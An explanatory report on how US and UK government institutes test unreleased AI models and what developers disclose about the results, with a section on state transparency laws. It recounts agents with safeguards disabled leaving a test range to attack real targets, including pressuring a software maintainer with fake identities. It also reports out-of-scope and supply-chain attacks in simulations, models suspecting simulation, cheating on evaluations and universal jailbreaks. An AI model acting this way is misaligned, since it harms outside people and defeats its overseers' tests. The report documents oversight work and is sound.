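# What AI developers must disclose about government safety tests of their unreleased models

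## How governments test AI models before release, and who publishes the results

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test some AI models before release. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give them early access by agreement. The testers look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and report privately to the developer. Their feedback can include measurements, weaknesses they found, recommendations or objections.

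The public mostly learns about government testing from the developer, if at all. When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A few paragraphs of the card may cover what the government testers did. If the testers publish nothing themselves, those paragraphs are the only public account, and outsiders can't tell whether the company selling the model has left anything out.

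### Two testers without a veto

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." The rest of this report uses the older abbreviation, CAISI.

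NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's mandate as signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This mandate has no statutory basis. As of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Congress had passed none of the bills lawmakers had drafted to give the center permanent legal standing.

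The UK's AISI also dates from 2023 and has tested frontier systems (the most capable models of the day) since November of that year, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It too depends on developers' consent, but it has much more funding than CAISI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gave AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two funding ratios are roughly consistent, because Transformer counted half of a two-year $10 million loan as part of CAISI's funding.

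Neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a release. AISI lacks direct regulatory powers, and Transformer wrote in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The newest American testing scheme rests on Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3(c) of the order does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Even the draft Great American AI Act, the more ambitious bill that Transformer described, would require developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

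Other parts of government can stop a model, however, and they used that power in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. According to Transformer, CAISI's director was briefed on the model's abilities and his office seems to have tested it days before it went offline, but senior officials and business leaders fought over the decision among themselves, and the test results had little influence. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it.

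The testers can't block a release, but they work for governments that sometimes can. A developer is free to ignore a bad result from CAISI, but an official with export-control powers may have read it too. That is one reason an investor might want to know about the result.

### From model access to feedback

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published on 5 May 2026, gives the fullest official outline of an American test. A developer signs an agreement and gives CAISI an unreleased model under it. CAISI's evaluators test the model, and evaluators from other agencies may join them, in a classified setting if necessary. The evaluators regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. The developer may then change the model or its safeguards, which NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".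 CAISI can continue testing after release. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

In that announcement, NIST did not specify whether the taskforce's feedback goes directly to the developer or through CAISI. It also did not specify the form, so the feedback on a given model might be a written report or a call between engineers. The form matters because a court or an investor can compare a written report with a system card, which is much harder to do with a call.

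Developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards". These safeguards include training that makes a model refuse certain requests and, often, separate filters that check its inputs and outputs. A safeguards-off test measures what the model can do without these protections. NIST's reason for such testing is thoroughness. When a model refuses a request, evaluators learn that the refusal works but very little about whether the model could have done the task.

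Suppose a model refuses nearly every request to attack a computer network when its filters are on, but completes half of the attacks in a test when they are off. The first result describes the product that customers get, and the second describes what the model can do if someone talks it past its filters, or steals it and runs it without them. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, believes the AI companies lack the security to keep a hostile state from stealing their models. Open-weight models don't need to be stolen because anyone can download them, and NIST (2026) noted in its assessment of one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, that people who run such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

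A developer can report only the first result in its system card without writing anything false, but a newspaper that reports only the second may well alarm readers about a product no customer can buy. Much of the later trouble over partial accounts arises from these two numbers.

### The American agreements

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first companies to sign agreements giving NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover all the frontier companies.

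At least at first, the government testers published their own reports. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude before release, and UK AISI still lists the reports on both. Anyone could compare the testers' account of o1 with OpenAI's. Whether the testers' feedback stays private, leaving only the developer's system card, therefore depends on what the testers choose to publish, or have permission to publish, in a given year.

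The announcement of 5 May 2026 added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, so all five major American developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware. Microsoft announced its agreements with both governments in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

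Within a week the Commerce Department had taken its announcement down. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the old address showed an error message on 11 May and later redirected to CAISI's home page. No official explained the deletion at the time. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed the executive order (carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*).

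### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), moved part of the testing towards the security agencies. In section 3(a), Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST has a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

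Section 3(b) gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The order sets the government's access period at up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", who may get it long before the public does. Journalists have often described this period loosely. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, for instance, describes it as up to 30 days before "wider release", down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

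The difference affects the timing of disclosure. A developer might plan to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 June. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 30 January. If the testers report a serious weakness in February, the developer may know about it for more than three months before publishing a system card, and may raise money from investors or sign contracts with customers in that time.

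Under section 3(a), the agencies are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the section does not provide for sharing them with the public. Access itself is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, whose scope is discussed below under secrecy. The detailed terms might clarify some of this, but the White House finalized the framework in August and had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

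### CAISI stops publishing its assessments

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The testing continued. The Journal's anonymous sources saw the instruction as partly a dispute over who was responsible for the work. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

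Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He did not specifically ask for the results on unreleased American models. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had served the country by exposing security flaws in the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He also backed the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together. He wrote that the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, but the only decision the order clearly gives the director is which models count as covered.

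The halt was either partial from the start or later eased. On 17 July CAISI released its assessment of GLM-5.2. Later in the summer it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment with the British of another Chinese model. In the autumn the renamed office issued guidance, included in NIST's news list, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. Both assessments cover models from Chinese developers, to whom the government owes no discretion, and give it a chance to criticize a rival. Neither includes CAISI's findings on an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

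System cards don't fill the gap. Transformer compared the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had listed several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have found things that the developers were not free to publish or preferred not to. Outsiders can't tell which, because only CAISI could settle the question and it has stopped reporting on American models.

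By November 2026 CAISI was in a weak position. The Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November that it had no permanent director. The White House had pushed out one appointee, Collin Burns, within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff might change or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. The AP also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. That is a little too broad, because CAISI published guidance in the autumn, but it is accurate for its assessments of American models.

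The administration has meanwhile relied on the companies to police themselves under a voluntary accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI firms signed in September. By early December, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee was to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they were following the accord. Such auditors are private contractors, and hiring them would not make CAISI's findings public.

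### AISI still publishes, but briefly lost access

UK AISI has continued to publish its work, including trends from two years of testing, joint work on Kimi K3, and research on evaluation methods. It also disclosed a failure of its own in an incident report, which described how AI agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's review of its year, its access rests on memoranda of understanding between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, and on a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for joint publications.

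A tester can publish results only for models it gets to test. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 to American bodies but not to AISI before launching it on 1 September 2026. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a House of Commons committee in writing that no organisation outside the US had received the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

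Later that month, Politico attributed this to a request from the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cairncross's office, that OpenAI and Anthropic not give their newest models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

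Accounts differ on how strict the request was. Politico and Bloomberg described a request for American testers to go before British ones. Butcher wrote that the White House had ordered companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials. The milder version fits better with AISI's early test of Astra, if American testers had already seen that model. It also matches Executive Order 14409, which puts the US government before the other trusted partners. Either version could have much the same effect on AISI, because a tester that gets a model only after launch can't contribute to the system card.

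On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request that AI developers not share models. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed the story, without comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher added that the restored access covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it followed lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Both accounts rely on the Telegraph's report. If that report is right, AISI is again the likelier source of an independent public account of an American model, but it depends on permission that the US government withdrew for some weeks in the autumn.

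When the testers don't publish their results, the public has to rely on what the developer says, and three bodies of law apply to those statements. AI statutes, such as California's SB 53, require some developers to publish certain documents about their models. Investor law makes a company liable for misleading statements in connection with the sale of its shares, and consumer law makes it liable for misleading statements to its customers. In both investor and consumer law, a fact is material if it is important enough that a reasonable investor or consumer would take it into account, and a half-truth is a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

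## What government testers report, and what developers have said about it

A developer could truthfully write "AISI tested the model before release" in a system card whatever feedback AISI gave, including an objection that the developer overruled. To judge a developer's account, readers need to know what kind of feedback the tester gave and the conditions under which it got its results.

### Four kinds of feedback

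Government testers' measurements are usually scores or counts. AISI has a set of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four grades of difficulty. On the expert tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Such figures describe a model's ability, and the developer decides whether to release it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 while Anthropic was still holding Mythos back, although AISI's results for the two models were similar, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* pointed out.

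A weakness is a particular way to make a model or its safeguards fail, such as a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the British government announced that AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A developer that writes only that AISI found a weakness therefore tells readers very little, because they need to know how long the search took, what the weakness allowed, and whether it still works.

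A recommendation is advice about what to do, such as adding a filter, limiting access or testing again before release. In October 2026 UK AISI published its view of the technical practices AI companies most urgently need, but that advice was for the whole industry. Advice on a single unreleased model would normally go to its developer privately.

An objection is a tester's statement that the developer should not release the model, or not on the planned terms. Neither tester can enforce an objection, but a developer has more reason to leave one out of a system card than anything else a tester might say. None of the published test results discussed below includes an objection. The testers may have had no objections, or may have kept them private.

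Suppose AISI tells a developer in one message that its model completed 6 of 10 simulated attacks, that a certain kind of request gets past the model's filter, that the developer should add another filter, and that the release should wait until someone has tested the new filter. The developer then writes in its system card that it fixed a weakness AISI had found. This statement is accurate about the filter but omits the six successful attacks and the advice to wait.

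### What a reader needs to interpret a result

Developers keep changing a model up to its release and often afterwards, so a test result applies only to the version tested. AISI tried two versions of Mythos on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network. The older version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A developer that quoted the older result when releasing the newer version would understate what the model could do.

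Ten attempts is also a small sample. Digital Watch gave GPT-5.5's score on The Last Ones as 2 of 10, and Yellow gave it as 3 of 10. A model with a 25% success rate would succeed exactly twice in ten attempts 28% of the time and exactly three times 25% of the time, so the two scores are almost the same evidence of ability. Even the improvement in Mythos from 3 to 6 could be partly luck. A model whose success rate stayed at 45% would succeed three times or fewer in about 27% of such tests and six times or more in about 26%. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had got through, which is better evidence that it had improved.

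Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. When the earlier Mythos failed at Cooling Tower, UK AISI noted that the model had got stuck in the part of the simulation that used ordinary office computers, so the result did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still improving at that limit, so a model that failed might succeed with a higher one.

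In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A count of successes therefore depends partly on whether testers excluded runs in which a model got its answer by a forbidden method.

When a developer says it has fixed a weakness, readers need to know who tested the fix, because a patch may stop the exact attack that the tester reported and miss a slightly different one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes checking the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and running new automated attacks. These checks are useful, but OpenAI ran them itself. A second attempt by the people who found the original weakness would be stronger evidence, because they have less reason than the developer to stop early.

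Finally, a reader has to know whether the safeguards were on during a test. The developers and AISI argued about this publicly after the July 2026 tests, described below.

### The reports of 2024 and 2025

In 2024, American and British government testers examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but their joint reports came out some weeks after customers had the models. UK AISI dates the Claude report to 19 November, after an October release, and the o1 report to 18 December, after a release in early December.

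Google faced a different complaint in 2025, that it had published too little about Gemini 2.5 Pro and published it too late. It opened an experimental version to the public in March but didn't publish a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, until April. Critics said the card included too few safety results. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments on safety testing and transparency it had made around the Seoul AI summit of 2024. AISI's list of posts has no report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so critics could not compare Google's account with a tester's.

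In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses that both CAISI and AISI had found in their systems. Some were found in tests before release and others in continuing tests, according to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025). On 13 September AISI published its own post about the two collaborations.

These reports are the clearest case of developers publishing government feedback, but they cover the kind that is easiest to publish. A company can present a weakness it has fixed as proof that it takes testing seriously. It is harder to present a high score for dangerous ability that way, and harder still to present an objection to release. The companies also chose which weaknesses to describe, so without a full list from the testers, an outsider couldn't tell whether the posts covered all of them or only those the companies had fixed.

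### The July 2026 tests and the dispute over test conditions

In July 2026 AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent (a model working by itself over many steps) tries to break into. It ran the ranges 122 times with seven models, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity, and had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools. These runs were not pre-release checks of a particular model.

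In 10 of the runs, an agent left the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real harm.

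The 19 actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs (8%), but the rate differed widely between models. Mythos 5 acted in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3%). Even these percentages are unreliable, because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, where later agents found and used them. AISI wrote that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

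AISI detected the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). Both organisations published their accounts on 4 August, and Axios reported the incident the same day in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). OpenAI described both of its model's actions in some detail and did not dispute that they went beyond the test. It said its model accounted for 2 of the 19 incidents but didn't give the number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate.

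OpenAI mainly argued that the tests used "reduced-safeguard configurations that did not reflect ordinary deployment". Anthropic similarly said that AISI's test settings did not match those of its standard production models and that the normal layers of protection were off, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. Anthropic also began its own investigation.

AISI agreed with them about the facts. It had written in its report that the conditions did not match how developers offer these models to the public, but it defended them as common practice for measuring the most a model can do. It also admitted that it had contributed to the incident. Nobody had told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But agents acted the same way in other runs where they had what they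 needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not expected deception this severe.

The software developer Simon Willison wrote that attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" once AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. He was surprised that AISI ran the agents without restricting their network access. His criticism of AISI's set-up is fair, and AISI has since promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. But his criticism is about the models having the opportunity to attack, and much of AISI's worry was about what they did with that opportunity.

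The developers' reply is a good answer to the claim that customers were likely to see the same behaviour, but a weaker answer to AISI. Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model's own training, including any training meant to stop it deceiving people. AISI had relied on that training when it gave the agents so few rules. The training is also the remaining safeguard if a classifier misses something or the developer's own staff run the model without one. AISI made a similar point in its report when it warned of harm from agents in internal research and other settings with privileged access.

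The tested and commercial versions may also be more alike than the reply suggests. The Next Web (2026) reported that when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, it planned to give vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests. The capability available to those teams would fall between the results of a test with safeguards off and one with every safeguard on.

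### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after AISI had tested it. The system card includes an unflattering section on AISI's findings.

AISI had built a new test after seeing real cases of models attacking open-source software. It placed Astra in simulations of hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. The simulation had no connection to any real network, and other language models generated the responses to Astra's actions. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

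OpenAI also reported AISI's main reason for caution, which was that Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked that out, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds. AISI was still running experiments on this when the card came out. OpenAI also reported that, in a separate test, AISI had found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

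The full card therefore gave a reasonably complete account of what AISI had found by then, but the opening overview did not. OpenAI listed seven points there as the most important things to know about the safety of the launch, and none mentions AISI's result. One point describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope", which is close to the behaviour AISI had tested.

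OpenAI based that claim on its own tests. In one, it gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted an out-of-bounds shortcut nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the figures as 48% and 0%. The Next Web then reported that OpenAI claimed Astra did not try to exceed its authorized scope "in testing". This is broader than OpenAI's result and hard to reconcile with the 60 runs in OpenAI's own card. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article on a security vendor's blog, Sarah Gooding called the announcement's comparison of the two models "unintentionally comical" next to the independent tests.

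The two sets of results are compatible. A model can leave a planted shortcut alone in one exercise and attack outside targets in another, and OpenAI warned in the card that its result of zero was limited evidence about other tasks. But that result came from a test without production safeguards. OpenAI had argued a month earlier that such tests did not reflect ordinary deployment, yet it cited this one, correctly labelled, in its launch announcement as evidence that customers could trust the model with more work. A developer that relies on a good result from a test without safeguards can't easily dismiss a bad result because the safeguards were off.

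On 28 September UK AISI published a post with a finding that is not in the card's AISI section. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

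The comparison with Sol matters more than the higher percentage for Astra. OpenAI had written in the card that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and that this made the company confident about deploying it widely even though it had become harder to monitor. AISI found the opposite for one serious kind of behaviour, which Astra showed more than four times as often as Sol. AISI's test covers a narrow set of situations and doesn't overturn OpenAI's broader results, which included a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But an investor or customer who had read only the card would not have known that a government tester had found Astra worse than Sol on this behaviour.

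It is also unclear whether OpenAI knew about the comparison. AISI may have told OpenAI about it before 3 September, or may have tested Sol only afterwards. The card's omission of the comparison doesn't show what AISI had told OpenAI. OpenAI revised the card several times that month, including once on the day after AISI's post, but none of the changes it listed from 9 to 29 September concerned AISI's results.

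AISI probably changed something between the 12% and 29.2% results, because the 12% comes from 499 runs and is unlikely to be far off through chance alone. It might have used different scenarios or model settings, or counted attacks differently. Readers can't compare the two percentages directly without knowing which, and the gap doesn't show that OpenAI reported the lower figure to make the model look better.

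### GPT-6.2 Astra

The card for OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is dated 17 November 2026. On 1 December, AISI announced that the model had beaten its hardest network test, Zero Energy. For the test, AISI simulated a fictional research company's network with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. The network contained no planted route for an attacker, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

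GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it finished, with one other cut short by an unrelated infrastructure problem, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in a row don't rule out occasional failure, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would get the same result in about one of every 20 sets of 12 attempts. The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

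The two successful models also differed in time and cost. Help Net Security reported that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A system card that listed only a perfect score for each model would not show this difference.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The models' safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and AISI had disabled one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI noted that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, and Engadget quoted it as saying that the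 models can probably do more than its published results show.

OpenAI had already disclosed the general conclusion in its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in OpenAI's own safety framework (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had explained this rating as the ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. AISI's researchers thought their findings supported the rating for both models, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Zero Energy is one small network, so the result illustrates the rating more than it proves it. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra also has a section on AISI's findings about misaligned behaviour, so OpenAI did report some government feedback on the model.

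The Zero Energy attempts may or may not have come before the release. AISI announced them two weeks after the card's date, but it could have run them earlier and given OpenAI the results privately. Without knowing when AISI ran them, a critic can't fairly accuse OpenAI of leaving the December result out of the November card.

### The accounts side by side

The table sets out the cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a developer's account and a tester's own publication both exist.

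| Case | What the tester found | Who published it, and when | What the developer wrote | What the developer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic systems, 2025. Some tests came before release and some after. | CAISI and AISI found security weaknesses. | Both developers and AISI, September 2025 | Both companies reported weaknesses found by both testers, outside a system card. | Unknown, because outsiders had no full list from the testers. |
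| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026. AISI was comparing test ranges, not checking a model before release. | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. | AISI and OpenAI, 4 August 2026 | OpenAI described its model's two actions in a post and stressed the reduced safeguards. | The number of runs, including the 35 with its own model. |
| GPT-6 Astra. AISI tested it before release. | Astra attacked out-of-bounds simulated targets in 12% of runs under one set of instructions. AISI later put the rate at 29.2%, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. | OpenAI, 3 September 2026; UK AISI, 28 September 2026 | OpenAI gave the first result in the body of the system card. | The first result from the card's overview, and AISI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI may not have had. |
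| GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing of the test is unclear. | The model broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in 12 of 12 attempts. | AISI, 1 December 2026 | OpenAI gave the model its Critical cyber rating in the system card of 17 November. | Unknown, because OpenAI may not have had the result when it wrote the card. |

CAISI's findings appear only in the 2025 case, when OpenAI and Anthropic were able to publish at least some of them. The 2026 cards that Transformer compared don't include any CAISI findings, so investors can't rely on the developers' earlier practice. The absence of findings doesn't show what CAISI told either company.

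## What AI laws require developers to publish

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety report when they release a new model. California's is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share most of their wording. Each requires a developer to summarize its own assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. None mentions CAISI, AISI or government testing in general.

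A developer may therefore have to tell the public that a government tester was involved, but not what the tester found. In the European Union, fuller reports go to a regulator, and the public gets a summary at most.

### Who has to publish under California's SB 53, and when

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier models in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to design a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). That work led to SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025.

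The text, which stands in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers this is mostly product information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize:

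- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, conducted under its own "frontier AI framework"
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

The framework is a separate document that explains how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must write, publish and follow it. The four summaries can go in a system card, so a company that already publishes detailed cards may need to change very little.

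A developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to CAISI for testing therefore doesn't trigger a report, but giving it to early customers to use does. In the earlier example, a developer gives its model to a few banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 June. The transparency report is due on 1 March if these companies use the model to defend their networks, but the developer can wait until 1 June if they are mainly evaluating it.

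The definition of catastrophic risk limits the report much more. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

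Much of what government testers look for falls outside this definition. If CAISI found that a model greatly helped human hackers who directed each step of an attack, the finding would not fit the cyberattack category, which covers only a model acting without meaningful oversight. AISI's Zero Energy results fit better, because GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, each broke into the simulated network without human guidance. Still, the developer would have to summarize such a result only if its assessment concerned harm on the scale the law requires.

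### Government testers as third-party evaluators

SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator". In ordinary English, a government institute that tests a company's model is a third party, and much of the law fits that reading. For instance, the definition of deployment excludes giving a model to "a third party" for evaluation, as developers do with AISI. The legislature also wanted the public to have more information about frontier AI. It would be odd if a developer had to report the involvement of a small testing company but could leave out a national institute that had tested the same model for longer.

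A developer could argue that "third-party evaluators" in SB 53 means private testers. Elsewhere in the law, lawmakers wrote "federal authority" or "federal government entity" when they meant a public body. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024, also list independent third-party evaluators and companies' home governments separately, so people in the industry might have understood the two as different when California passed the law.

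The broader reading is still better, because nothing in SB 53 excludes public bodies from the term and the Seoul list had a different purpose. A cautious developer would include government testers under either reading, since naming them reveals little and omitting them risks a dispute with the state's attorney general.

### From involvement to findings

Even if AISI counts as a third-party evaluator, a developer can report the extent of AISI's involvement without reporting what AISI found. For example, the developer could write that AISI tested the model for three weeks, with safeguards on and off, for cyber and biological risks. A separate item in SB 53 covers the results of assessments under the developer's framework.

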